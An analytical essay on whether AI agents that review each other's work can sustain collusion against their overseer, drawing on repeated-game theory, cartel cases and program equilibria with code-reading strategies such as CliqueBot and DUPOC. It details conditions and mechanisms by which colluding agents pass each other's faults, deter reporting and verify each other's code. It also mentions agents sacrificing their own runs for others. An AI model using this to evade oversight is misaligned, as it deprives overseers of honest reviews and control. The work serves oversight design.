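# Do Fast, Transparent AI Agents Find It Easier to Sustain Coordination Against Their Overseers?

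## The question and the game theory it needs

AI agents are programs that pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. Most now run on large language models. Companies deploy them in groups and often have them check one another, since nobody can read everything a group produces. These checks fail if the agents settle into letting each other's faults through. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, have worked out many of the conditions under which such an arrangement lasts. Whether it lasts depends partly on how well the parties see each other's actions, how quickly they react and, for programs, whether they can read each other's code. Software can outdo people in all three respects, which raises the question of whether AI agents will find it easier to sustain coordination against their overseers.

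### Two agents that review each other's work

Suppose two coding agents, A and B, work at a software company. Each writes a module and then reviews the other's. Both modules have a fault, and each agent notices the fault in the module it reviews. It can approve the module or report the fault, and the company has told both agents to report. The company is the overseer, meaning the person, institution or system that sets the agents' task and can check, correct, penalise or remove them.

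Suppose each agent acts only to maximize its own score. An agent gains 2 points if its module is accepted, loses 1 point if its module is rejected, and gains 1 point for reporting a fault as a reviewer. The scores in the four possible outcomes are as follows, with A's before B's.

| | B passes A's module | B reports A's module |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes B's module** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A reports B's module** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

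A scores higher by reporting, whatever B does. Reporting gives A 3 rather than 2 if B passes A's module, and 0 rather than −1 if B reports it. B faces the same comparison, so mutual reporting is the only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Yet both agents would prefer mutual passing. Game theorists call any game with payoffs in this order a Prisoner's Dilemma. They write T for the temptation payoff (3), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (2), P for the punishment of mutual defection (0) and S for the payoff of the exploited player (−1).

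In game theory, "cooperation" describes only how the players treat each other. In the review case, cooperation between A and B harms the company, which ships two faulty modules. The temptation to defect, which leaves both agents worse off than if they had cooperated, therefore protects the overseer. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, apply the same reasoning to safety protocols in which AI agents challenge or evaluate one another. The paper treats collusion as mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma when each agent is tempted to report, and its experiments use the same four payoffs.

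The temptation to report depends on how the overseer scores the agents, and some scoring rules remove it. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) and *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) study a game in which two language-model agents accept or reject each other's work. An agent may accept only after receiving its peer's complete work log, but the log is always too large for the channel between them, so an agent that follows the rule must reject. Yet the game awards 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct. In the version that Luo and colleagues use, the work is correct about 87 per cent of the time, so accepting blindly earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting as the rule requires earns 1.3. Each agent gains by breaking the rule no matter what the other does. The game is therefore not a Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither agent needs to threaten the other to keep it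 breaking the rule.

### What counts as collusion

Collusion is coordination that benefits the agents by their own goals and defeats the purpose the overseer set. Many definitions also include secrecy or intent. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, say the word generally means secretive cooperation at somebody else's expense. For AI systems, they define it more broadly as unwanted cooperation, and they note that it is hard to ascribe intent to a simple trading algorithm. According to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), Foxabbott and colleagues had also dropped secrecy and intent because the harm occurs with or without them. The looser definition suits the review case, because A and B could approve each other's faulty modules in a log that anyone can read, and the faults would still ship.

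A sceptic can go further and say that collusion is just cooperation that someone disapproves of. This objection has force. When a monitoring agent reports a coding agent to a human, the monitor and the human cooperate at the coding agent's expense, and the only reason not to call that collusion is a judgement about whose purposes count. Companies also train agents to divide up large tasks and follow shared plans, and the same abilities would help a group work against its overseer. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, call the difficulty of telling beneficial coordination from harmful coordination the "boundary problem" and list it among the field's open challenges. Defining collusion relative to the overseer's purpose settles whose disapproval counts, but it does not make the two kinds of coordination look any different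 from outside, and a measure that hampers one will often hamper the other.

Some collusion succeeds only if enough agents take part, such as when a group refuses correction together. An agent may hold back from this kind of collusion because it might end up acting alone, even if there is no reward for reporting the others.

### Repetition and the threshold of one third

Agents that share a codebase for weeks review each other many times. In a repeated game, the same players play the same game round after round, and each can respond to what happened before. The discount factor, δ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A payoff two rounds away has weight δ². The discount factor can represent impatience or a fixed probability that the players meet again after each round, since both enter the calculation in the same way. The experiments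 that Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) survey in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* typically create such a probability by using a random draw after each round to decide whether the game continues.

A trigger strategy is a plan to cooperate until somebody deviates and to punish from then on. In its harshest form, A passes B's modules until B reports one of A's, and afterwards A reports in every round. Suppose both agents follow this plan. Each then expects

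2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ).

An agent that reports today collects 3 at once. From the next round on both agents report, so it collects 0 for ever after. Passing is at least as good as reporting when

2 / (1 − δ) ≥ 3, that is, when δ ≥ 1/3.

In the general notation, the threshold is (T − R) / (T − P), which here is (3 − 2) / (3 − 0). The comparison is the same in every later round because the agents face the same future in each. The threat is also credible because mutual reporting is an equilibrium of the single round, so neither agent gains by abandoning the punishment alone once it has begun.

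With δ at 0.2, the stream of mutual passing is worth 2.5, so an agent would rather take the 3. With δ at 0.5, the stream is worth 4. The threshold of one third is low. A pair with a one-in-three chance of another round after each round plays only one and a half rounds on average, yet the threat is already enough to sustain mutual passing. The threshold depends on the payoffs, however. If the company doubled the credit for a reported fault to 2 points, T would rise to 4 and P to 1, and the threshold would double to 2/3.

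Cooperation collapses if both agents know in advance which round is the last. In that round, neither has any future cooperation to lose by reporting, so both report. The same is then true of the round before it, and of every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, call the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma the classic example of this collapse. They also concede that anecdotes and experiments both suggest that players cooperate in long but finite games. One explanation is that each player allows for a small chance that the other is not simply maximising its own score, which makes a reputation for cooperating worth keeping.

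The review case is an instance of the folk theorem. Under this theorem, if the players in an infinitely repeated game care enough about the future, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium outcome as long as it gives each player more on average than the others could hold it down to. An agent that always reports never scores below 0, so any achievable pair of positive averages qualifies. Examples include mutual passing, at 2 each; taking turns as the only one who reports, at about 1 each; and lopsided arrangements in which A does much better than B. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a version in which carrying out each punishment is also in the punishers' interest. This version always holds for two players, but for larger groups it needs a condition that lets the group reward those who punish.

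### What the agents see and what the overseer sees

The threshold of one third assumes that B finds out that A reported its module and reacts soon enough. Observation is what agents learn about each other's actions, and without it B could not react to A's report. The reaction lag is the time between one agent's deviation and the others' response. It was one round in the calculation, so the deviator collected its 3 points only once. A shorter lag leaves less to gain from deviating, although speed combined with noisy observation can have the opposite effect.

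The calculation did not include code transparency, which is how much agents can learn about each other's programs. Code transparency concerns what an agent would do, rather than what it has been observed doing. An agent that can read the other's program can make its own choice depend on that program, and this can support cooperation even in a single round, in what theorists call a program equilibrium. Such full access is rare. Duclaux and colleagues point out that agents may know little more about each other than that they come from the same model family.

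The three features need not occur together. For example, two agents behind a fast interface may respond within milliseconds but never learn each other's verdicts, and copies of the same model may predict each other well without a shared log.

All three describe what passes between the agents, not what the overseer learns about them. Economists use "monitoring" for both, but it is clearer to use the word only for the overseer. Idowu and colleagues argue that stable collusion requires colluders to detect cheating among themselves and punish it credibly, and that it thrives when outsiders such as regulators or auditors watch poorly. Visibility among the agents therefore helps collusion, while visibility to the overseer hinders it, and a single design choice can increase both. If the company posts every review verdict in a channel that all its agents read, it can audit more easily, but B also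 learns at once when A has defected. A log that only the company can read makes auditing easier without informing B. A private message board among the agents can inform B without helping the company audit.

### Existence, selection and goals

Discussions of colluding AI often conflate three claims that each need a different kind of evidence: that a collusive equilibrium exists, that agents would reach it, and that agents have goals that make it attractive.

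Given the payoffs, we can calculate whether an equilibrium that sustains coordination exists. For A and B, the trigger strategy is such an equilibrium exactly when δ ≥ 1/3. Most theoretical arguments about speed and transparency concern whether such a condition becomes easier or harder to meet.

The folk theorem does not determine which equilibrium agents will reach, a problem called equilibrium selection. Reporting in every round remains an equilibrium at every discount factor, and an agent that expects the other to report has no reason to pass. Rescaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, the payoffs of the review case match those of an experiment that Roth and Murnighan ran in 1978. Dal Bó and Fréchette used data from later experiments to estimate how people would play that game once they had experience. In their fifteenth repeated game, about 20 per cent of subjects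 would open by cooperating if the chance of another round were 0.105, 50 per cent if it were 0.5, and 81 per cent if it were 0.895. Cooperation is comfortably sustainable at 0.5, yet under random pairing only about one pair in four would start with both players cooperating. It still matters whether a cooperative equilibrium exists, because Dal Bó and Fréchette had found in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that cooperation declines with experience to low levels where no equilibrium supports it. How far any of this carries over to language models, which may share training data or be copies of each other, is an empirical question.

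The claim about goals concerns the numbers in the table, which the calculation takes as given. Suppose A and B care about the company's product, so that each also loses 2 points for every faulty module that ships. Mutual passing then gives each agent −2. Every outcome except mutual reporting gives them a combined score below zero, but each agent can still guarantee itself at least 0 by reporting, so collusion cannot be an equilibrium, however patient, fast or transparent the agents are.

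Goals can also make collusion easier than the table suggests. Hammond and colleagues' definition of collusion includes agents whose interests complement one another and jointly conflict with what people want. If A and B each value the other's score as much as their own, each does better by passing the other's module whatever the other does. Passing yields 4 rather than 2 if the other passes, and 2 rather than 0 if the other reports. Some agents may already have similar goals. Duclaux and colleagues cite agents in a 2026 OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation that ended their own runs to obtain information for others, which looks irrational if each agent wanted only its own success. Agents with such goals would collude in a single round without seeing each other's verdicts, and an overseer could not stop them just by slowing their reactions or hiding their actions from one another.

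## Theory of repeated play: reaction speed and observation

The threshold of one third was calculated with time counted in rounds, which hides the effect of speed. Suppose instead that A and B exchange modules continuously, so the scores in the table become points per day, and that each agent discounts the future at a rate of r per day. If the company reassigns agents at random and a given pair has roughly a 10 per cent chance of being split up on any day, r is about 0.1 even for agents that are otherwise perfectly patient. A payoff that arrives after L days has weight e^(−rL), which replaces the discount factor δ when L is the reaction lag.

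### Clear observation

Suppose that B always learns correctly whether A has reported its module. If A starts reporting, it earns 3 points a day until B reacts L days later, and nothing from then on. Passing is at least as good for A when

e^(−rL) ≥ 1/3, that is, when rL ≤ ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

With r at 0.1, the agents can sustain mutual passing if the lag is at most about eleven days. Two people who checked each other's verdicts once a week would also meet that condition, so at these payoffs collusion does not require the speed of software.

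Speed matters more when the temptation is greater. Suppose the company awards a credit of b points for a reported fault instead of 1. Then T is 2 + b and P is b − 1, the threshold for δ becomes b/3, and the condition on the lag becomes rL ≤ ln(3/b). A credit of 2.9 points would end collusion between agents that need more than about eight hours to react. Agents that react within a minute could keep colluding at any credit up to about 2.9998 points. At 3 points, mutual reporting gives the agents as much as mutual passing, so a fast pair can sustain collusion at almost every credit for which it prefers mutual passing to mutual reporting.

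The lag includes more than an agent's decision time, because B cannot retaliate until it has found out what A did and another of A's modules has come up for review. If the company publishes verdicts only on Fridays, the lag can be a week even for an agent that responds in milliseconds.

The condition depends on the interest rate and the lag only through their product, so halving the lag helps the colluders as much as halving the interest rate. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, found that this equivalence holds only when partners observe each other perfectly.

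### Fast agents and a known end

Cooperation unravels backwards from a known last round, and shorter rounds do not obviously help. If a project lasts exactly 40 hours and the agents need a minute to react, we can treat it as a game of 2,400 rounds, and cooperation unravels in the same way. Several theorists asked whether this backward argument holds when the reaction time shrinks to zero.

Simon and Stinchcombe (1989), in *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time*, treat continuous time as "discrete time, but with a grid that is infinitely fine". They define the outcome of a set of strategies as the limit of its outcomes on finer and finer grids. In that limit the backward argument cannot start, because no moment comes immediately before the end. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, explain that Simon and Stinchcombe reach a definite prediction by discarding any strategy that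 never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse, then repeating this on the strategies that remain. In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only outcome left is cooperation from beginning to end.

*Continuous Time Repeated Games* (Bergin and Macleod, 1993) gives a much less specific prediction. In its model, players cannot reverse an action for a brief interval, and that interval shrinks towards zero. The set of equilibria is often as large as in the folk theorem, and it still includes mutual reporting throughout the game. On this account, instant reactions make collusion possible despite a deadline, but not the expected result.

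Real agents always have some lag, but Friedman and Oprea show why they may still sustain coordination if the lag is short. Suppose the scores in the table are now points per hour and the project lasts 40 hours. Each agent passes until the other reports or until a switching time it has chosen, and reports from then on. If A knew B's switching time, its best reply would be to switch one lag earlier. It would then earn 3 points per hour rather than 2 for the length of the lag, and it would avoid the −1 per hour it would otherwise earn while reacting to B. Compared with waiting for B to move, A gains 2 points times the lag in hours. That is 2 points in a project worth 80 if the lag is one hour, and less than a thousandth of a point if the lag is one second. If A misjudges and switches ten hours before B would have, it loses nearly 20 points.

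A shorter lag therefore reduces the reward for moving just ahead of the other agent but barely changes the cost of moving far too early. An agent that ignores tiny gains has little reason to stop cooperating until the project is almost over. But if both agents pursue every gain, however small, and each expects the other to do so, cooperation still unravels at any lag above zero. A trading program that optimizes exactly might behave almost this way. A language model seems less likely to, because it would have to reason back through 144,000 one-second rounds and expect its partner to do the same.

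Friedman and Oprea also concede that they study one of several classes of near-equilibria, although their experiments with people fit its predictions well. They cite a contrary 1993 result by Huberman and Glance, in which cooperation in a spatial version of the game disappeared when players moved at different times. The artificial requirement that everyone move at once had been supporting that cooperation.

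### Noisy observation and price wars

All of this assumes that B never mistakes what A has done. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied cartels in which each firm sees the market price but not how much its rivals produce. The price falls if a rival secretly overproduces or if demand is weak, so no firm can be sure whether a rival cheated. The firms can still collude by starting a price war whenever the price drops below a trigger level.

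In equilibrium no firm cheats, so the firms know that every price war results from bad luck. They still have to start price wars, because if they forgave low prices whenever cheating seemed unlikely, cheating would go unpunished.

A and B would face the same problem if the company kept verdicts and scores secret, so that the agents saw only a shared feed of alerts about delayed releases. Releases are delayed for many reasons, but more often when a reviewer has reported a fault. To deter each other from reporting faults, the agents would sometimes have to stop passing each other's faulty modules after a run of delays, even though neither had reported anything. During those periods, the company would get honest reviews without having detected any collusion.

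We can work out what false alarms cost the agents if play is symmetric, meaning that both agents always follow the same plan and suffer the same punishment. Let v be each agent's average score per day in the best equilibrium of this kind. Let p be the probability that the signal for punishment appears within one lag while both agents pass, and q the probability that it appears if one of them reports. Let D be the amount by which the signal reduces each agent's expected future average. With δ standing for e^(−rL) again, the value of colluding is

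v = (1 − δ) × 2 + δ(v − pD).

An agent that reports gains 1 point a day until the others can react, but makes the punishment likelier. It has no reason to report if

(1 − δ) × 1 ≤ δ(q − p)D.

Punishment hurts both agents, so they will choose the smallest D that satisfies this condition, and the two sides will be equal. Substituting into the first equation gives

v = 2 − p/(q − p) = 2 − 1/(l − 1),

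where l = q/p is how many times likelier the signal is after a deviation. Fudenberg and Levine (2005), in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, derive the same formula for a closely related game. They write the loss as pg/(q − p), where g is the gain from deviating, which is 1 point here.

The loss depends only on how well the signal separates deviation from bad luck. The agents must be patient enough for the formula to apply, because the harshest available punishment is mutual reporting forever, so D cannot exceed v. Patience beyond that point does not reduce the loss from a given trigger, though it may let the agents switch to a more selective one. The signal must also be more than 1.5 times as likely after a deviation as without one. Otherwise the formula gives zero or less, and agents can get zero by always reporting.

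### Signals of bad news and good news

Shortening the lag raises or lowers l, depending on the kind of event the agents see. Suppose delay alerts arrive at random, averaging 1 a day while both agents pass and 3 a day while one of them reports. Pearce and colleagues call this kind of signal bad news because its arrival is evidence of a deviation.

If the agents react quickly, they will almost never see more than one alert before they can act, so their only useful trigger is a single alert. Over a lag of L days, at least one alert appears with probability 1 − e^(−L) while both pass and 1 − e^(−3L) after a deviation. The ratio is

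l = 1 + e^(−L) + e^(−2L),

which tends to 3 as the lag shrinks. The value of collusion therefore tends to 2 − 1/2 = 1.5 points a day. Fast agents can still collude, at the cost of a quarter of what they would earn with clear observation.

A slower pair could do better. If the agents can change their behaviour only once a day, they can wait for the day's total and punish only after three or more alerts. That many alerts occur on about 8 per cent of days when both pass and 58 per cent of days when one reports, a ratio of about 7.2. Collusion is then worth about 1.84 points a day. The longer lag gives a deviator more time to profit, but it also allows more evidence to build up, which matters more when the agents are patient.

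Now suppose that the feed announces completed releases instead. The announcements are good news. They arrive at a rate of 3 a day while both agents pass and only 1 a day while one reports. Under a short lag, the only sign of a deviation is that nothing has arrived. Silence for L days has probability e^(−3L) if both pass and e^(−L) if one reports, so

l = e^(2L) and v = 2 − 1/(e^(2L) − 1).

With a lag of one day, v is again about 1.84. It falls to 1.42 at half a day and 0.46 at a quarter of a day. Below about 0.2 days, or five hours, v is negative and mutual reporting is the only symmetric equilibrium. At that lag, the probability of silence is about 55 per cent when nobody has deviated and 82 per cent when somebody has. Agents that punished every silence would therefore spend most of their time punishing each other when nobody had deviated.

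Pearce and colleagues showed that, with noisy observation, a lower interest rate always makes more cooperation possible. When the interest rate is already low, however, letting players change their actions more often or reporting accumulated information to them sooner always makes less cooperation possible.

Fast agents cannot escape the problem by agreeing to judge the feed only at the end of the day if they still read it continuously, because what they learn during the day changes their incentives. Suppose the rule is to punish three alerts in a day. If two have arrived by noon, a third is quite likely, and each agent has a strong reason to avoid causing it. If none has arrived by late evening, an agent can report the last few modules of the day with little risk. The rule gives good incentives when agents see only the day's total, but agents who watch the alerts arrive can learn from them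 when it is safe to deviate. Agents that could bind themselves to read the feed only once a day would get the slower pair's result.

### When quick reactions rule out collusion

*Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) considers two firms that sell the same product and choose how much to produce. It proves that as the interval between decisions shrinks towards zero, the best profit the firms can sustain falls to what they would make without colluding. The proof requires that noisy information arrives continuously and without sudden events, that the firms can respond to it quickly, and that it depends only on total output, so it does not show which firm overproduced.

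The reason is how noise accumulates. Suppose that A and B see only an index of accepted work that drifts up and down. Its daily change has a standard deviation of 1, and the average change is lower by 1 when one agent deviates by reporting. Let r be 0.1. If the agents react once a day, they can punish whenever the change is at least 2.5 standard deviations below normal. They will then punish by mistake on 0.6 per cent of days when neither deviates, and correctly on 6.7 per cent of days when one does. The formula gives a value of about 1.9.

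If they react ten times a day instead, a deviation shifts the index a tenth as much in each interval, but the standard deviation of the noise falls only to about a third of what it was. The best trigger then yields about 1.25. If they react every 15 minutes, no trigger works. A trigger that avoids frequent false alarms catches too few deviations to deter them, and a more sensitive one destroys more value than collusion creates.

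Collusion can fail in this way even when it is easy to see. Sannikov and Skrzypacz simulate prices in a market where the price level makes it obvious whether the firms are colluding. The firms still cannot sustain collusion, because a small deviation over a short interval is almost impossible to detect. Similarly, AI agents might be unable to deter deviations among themselves even when an overseer could tell from the long-run record whether they were colluding.

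The firms cannot sustain collusion with asymmetric plans either. In many repeated games, players can avoid punishing everyone by making a suspected deviator compensate the other. If A and B knew who had reported, they could do this by having the deviator keep passing modules while the other reported for a while. Together they would lose 2 points a day, compared with 4 when both report. But an index that reflects only the total cannot identify the deviator. If a fall in the index led A to compensate B, B would gain by causing a fall. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that such schemes fail in their model even when firms can sign binding contracts to pay each other according to the observed price.

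The lysine cartel, which fixed the price of an animal feed additive in the 1990s, ran into this difficulty. Its members first tried to keep to a target price. When prices fell, they accused one another but could not tell who was at fault. They then had their trade association collect each company's sales figures every month, and a company that had sold more than its share had to buy from those that had sold less. The new system showed who had deviated and replaced a continuous stream of price information with a monthly total, which removed two of the three conditions.

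AI agents would easily meet the condition on speed. They would meet the condition on totals if their overseer showed them only the team's combined pass rate, but not if they could see a review log with names. The condition that information arrives without sudden events is the least likely to hold, since agents mostly learn from separate events such as verdicts, messages, test results and merged code. A figure that averages thousands of small events might come close to meeting it. A and B, with a shared log of verdicts, would fail both conditions on information, so the impossibility result would not apply to them. Agents that could message each other privately could also copy the cartel's solution and exchange individual reports.

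The result is also fragile. Fudenberg and Levine study a long-lived player who faces a series of short-lived opponents. They find that no cooperation survives in the limit if cheating changes only the average of a continuous signal. If cheating also makes the signal even slightly more erratic, extreme readings become strong evidence of cheating, and the best equilibrium can approach full efficiency. They therefore describe the case of constant variability as a knife-edge. The number of available actions may also matter. Sannikov and Skrzypacz let each firm choose from a continuous range of quantities, and they note that in the two-action game of Pearce and colleagues, asymmetric play may achieve some cooperation where symmetric play achieves none. The review case also has two actions, so the symmetric values above may understate how much A and B could gain.

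### What better information adds

More accurate information usually helps colluders, although faster information can hurt them. Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, compares signals using the statistician David Blackwell's standard, under which one signal is better than another if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. A better signal by this standard can only enlarge the set of payoffs that the players can sustain. This is easy to see when everyone sees the same signal, because the players can always agree to act as if it were noisier than it is, so they lose nothing when it improves.

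This is consistent with the results about speed, because Kandori keeps the timing of decisions fixed and improves what the players know at each decision. Reading a feed every minute instead of every day splits the same evidence into smaller pieces and lets the players act between them. A single design choice could make both changes. If the company replaced a daily summary of alerts with a live log that named each reviewer, the agents would get information that was both faster and far more precise, and the added precision would probably matter more. The live log brings A and B close to clear observation, and when observation is clear, a shorter lag can only help them.

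Kandori's intuition depends on shared signals. Often each agent has evidence that the others cannot see, and then communication may determine whether collusion is possible. Antitrust laws in many countries restrict communication between competing firms, on the premise that less communication means less collusion. Awaya and Krishna observe that this link seems self-evident but is hard to establish formally. They and several other economists show that firms may need to communicate in order to collude if they observe each other's behaviour poorly enough, because communication can in effect improve their monitoring.

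In the formula for v, pooling evidence can raise l and therefore v. Suppose that agents B and C each watch A, and that each separately gets a warning that is twice as likely if A has deviated. If one warning triggers punishment, l is 2 and v is 1. If the agents punish only when both B and C have had a warning, and the warnings are independent, l is 4 and v rises to about 1.67. However, B and C must be willing to report what they saw, and if punishment would hurt them too, each would prefer to keep quiet about a warning. One remedy is to compare the agents' reports, which works when their private evidence is normally correlated. Frequent disagreement with the others then reveals that an agent is misreporting, and an agent that has deviated may no longer be able to predict what the others have seen.

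More information can also undermine collusion. In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) explain that transparency among firms makes deviations easier to detect and helps a cartel adapt its plan to current conditions, but also helps each firm choose the most profitable time and place to cheat. They illustrate this last effect by retelling an example in which two sellers must each bring a cart of either ice cream or umbrellas to a park. If neither knows the weather, one can bring ice cream and the other umbrellas, and each expects half of a monopolist's profit. If both hear the forecast, both bring whichever product will sell, and they compete away part of the profit.

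A similar thing can happen to A and B. Suppose that they observe each other clearly, and that the credit for a reported fault is set at random each round, with a 75% chance of 0.5 points and a 25% chance of 2.5 points. The average is 1 point, as in the original game. If the agents learn the credit only after they have acted, the temptation in every round is 1, and they can pass in every round when δ is at least 1/3. If they know the credit beforehand, they must resist a temptation of 2.5 in the high-credit rounds, and the threshold rises to 0.56. When δ is between those values, knowing the credit beforehand prevents them from colluding in every round, although they may still collude in the low-credit rounds.

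Sugaya and Wolitzky's main theorem concerns cartels that divide up a market, with each firm keeping to its home territory, where its costs are lowest. A firm notices at once if a rival enters its territory, and it can set its own price without knowing about demand elsewhere. Detailed data about rivals' sales would therefore do little to help it detect cheating or plan, but would help it see when invading a rival's territory would be most profitable. Under these conditions, firms that observe one another more precisely need more patience to keep to the agreement.

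Several real cartels deliberately kept their members ignorant in this way. Members of a cartel in isostatic graphite, an industrial form of carbon, passed around a calculator into which each secretly entered its sales, so that everyone saw only the total. Other cartels gave their figures to an intermediary that returned only aggregates. Legal compliance does not easily explain this caution, since the firms were already breaking the law. However, Sugaya and Wolitzky describe the statistical link between divided markets and coarse data in their sample of cartels as weak, and their companion papers give conditions under which full transparency is best for the colluders.

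The lysine and graphite cartels seem to have drawn opposite lessons about sharing individual sales figures. Lysine producers could not otherwise tell who was overselling, so the figures helped them. In a market divided into home territories, as graphite's was, an intruder is visible without such figures. AI agents may resemble either case. Two agents that approve work in a common queue, with no record of who approved what, are like the lysine producers. Agents that each control their own part of a codebase, and would notice immediately if another agent interfered, are closer to the graphite cartel. Showing these agents more of each other's work might weaken their arrangement.

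Secrecy can also protect a single planned deal. In *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner examine a bidding ring whose members agreed in advance who would win a contract. When the ring feared defection, it kept the chosen winner's bid secret from the other members. A defector could not be sure of undercutting a bid it did not know, so it risked breaking the agreement without winning the contract. According to the model, the winner should also randomize its bid. The paper's 2026 version uses the ring's bids to estimate that randomization may raise the firms' profits by about 56 per cent.

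An intermediary can also choose what each party learns. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, model a pricing algorithm that serves competing firms. It observes demand or costs and discloses them selectively to maximize the firms' joint profit. The best policy is to reveal conditions up to a cutoff and, above it, to reveal only that the cutoff has been passed. A more accurate algorithm harms consumers whenever better information would harm them under a monopoly. In a group of AI agents, an orchestrator that assigns work and decides what each agent sees could control information in the same way. If it shared the agents' aims, it could tell them enough to catch one another defecting while hiding when an agent would gain most from reporting the others.

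## Theory of agents that can read each other's code

Code transparency can support cooperation even in a single round, because each agent can respond to what the other is about to do. Suppose that A and B each write a program to review the other's module instead of reviewing it themselves. Each program reads the full text of the other program, then either passes the module or reports it. The scores are the same as before, and there is only one round. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither agent could score higher by replacing its own program while the other program stays the same.

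### Cooperating with an exact copy

The simplest cooperative program compares texts. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot:

```
CliqueBot(other):
    if other is identical to CliqueBot: return PASS
    else: return REPORT
```

Two copies of CliqueBot pass each other's modules, so A and B score 2 each. If A submits any other program, B's CliqueBot reports A's module. A then scores 0 if its new program reports and −1 if it passes, so A cannot gain by switching. CliqueBot has to recognise its own text, which is possible because programmers know how to write programs that reproduce their own source code (*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, 2022).

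This argument uses no discount factor. If the company awards b points for a reported fault, A earns at most b − 1 points by switching, so a pair of CliqueBots remains an equilibrium for rewards as high as 3 points. Agents in a repeated game approach that 3-point limit only as their reaction lag shrinks to zero. Reading code works like an instant reaction, because B's program responds to A's switch before A has gained anything from it.

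Tennenholtz, who defined program equilibrium in 2004, used the same device to prove a folk theorem. It covers roughly the same outcomes as the folk theorem for repeated games, but the agents don't need to be patient. They pick one of these outcomes and both submit the same program, which plays its part in that outcome against a copy of itself and punishes any other program. For example, the program could have A always pass and B pass only half the time. A would score 0.5 on average and B 2.5, but A would still have no reason to switch, since any other program would earn it at most 0.

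*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) studies commitments that depend on other people's commitments, such as a firm's promise to match a rival's price. In its model, a single set of available commitments is enough to reach every feasible outcome of a two-player game that gives each player at least what they could guarantee themselves. The paper therefore calls the potential of conditional commitments "essentially unlimited".

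### Whether the displayed program is the one that runs

The argument assumes that B's program reads the program that A will actually run. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) builds this into its definitions by giving every agent a valid copy of its own source code. If A could display CliqueBot but run a program that reports, it would score 3 rather than 2. When agents lose nothing by such a swap and nobody can detect it, displayed code is no evidence of what will run, and the agents are back in the original game, where both report.

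However, the agents can tolerate some risk of deception. Suppose a check exposes a false display with probability c, early enough for B's program to report A's module. A then scores 3 with probability 1 − c and 0 with probability c. Faking does not raise A's expected score if 3(1 − c) ≤ 2, so the check needs to work only one time in three. The company could accidentally supply such a check by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each program it runs so that auditors can confirm the version. A and B could then use the fingerprints to confirm that the code they read is the code being run.

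An agent cannot avoid the consequences of reporting by changing its mind after B's program has finished reading, because the reasoning behind that change is part of the code that B's program read. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, makes this point about programs that rely on proofs, where it is logically impossible for one to exploit the other. The point holds only if nothing outside the code can override the verdict, so it does not apply to an agent that writes down a policy but remains free to ignore it.

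### Proofs instead of copies

CliqueBot is brittle because it compares the text of programs rather than their behaviour. If B adds a comment to its copy, or changes one character in an existing comment, the two programs behave as before towards everyone else but report each other. The same happens if one agent writes CliqueBot in Python and the other in C++. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A list of acceptable programs would help only if the agents agreed on it beforehand. Brittleness may matter less for copies of a single AI model, which share the same weights, but their behaviour also depends on their instructions and memories, which usually differ.

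A more robust program would look at what the other program does. Barasz and colleagues propose one called FairBot, which passes if it can prove, from the other program's code, that the other will pass its module. Critch and colleagues study a version with a limit on the length of the proof. They call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

```
DUPOC(k)(other):
    for each text of at most k characters:
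        if the text is a valid proof that
           other, given DUPOC(k), returns PASS:
            return PASS
    return REPORT
```

No program can exploit DUPOC as long as its proof system proves only true statements. If the other program will report, there is no proof that it will pass, so DUPOC reports too. If the other program always passes, there is a short proof that it will, and DUPOC passes if k is large enough.

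When DUPOC meets a copy of itself, both pass if k is large, though this is harder to see. Each copy passes only if it first finds a proof that the other passes, so it looks as if neither can begin, and both should run out their searches and report. Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and about 95 per cent wrongly answered that both programs would report.

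The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. Under the theorem, a proof system that can prove "if p is provable, then p is true" for some statement p can also prove p. Here, p is the statement that both copies of DUPOC pass. It follows from the code that a short enough proof of p would make p true, because both searches would succeed, so p meets the theorem's condition.

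The proof avoids the apparent circle by using a statement that refers to itself. Leaving aside the limit on length, it runs as follows.

1. Logicians know how to construct a statement S that means "if S is provable, then both programs pass".
2. Suppose that S is provable. Checking a proof is a mechanical task, so the system can also prove that S is provable. Together with S, this gives a proof that both programs pass.
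3. Both programs are searching for such a proof, so they find it and pass. We have now shown that if S is provable, both programs pass. But that is what S means, so we have proved S.
4. Since S is provable, both programs pass.

Neither program has to wait for the other to commit, because the proof exists as soon as both programs do, and each program finds it through its own search.

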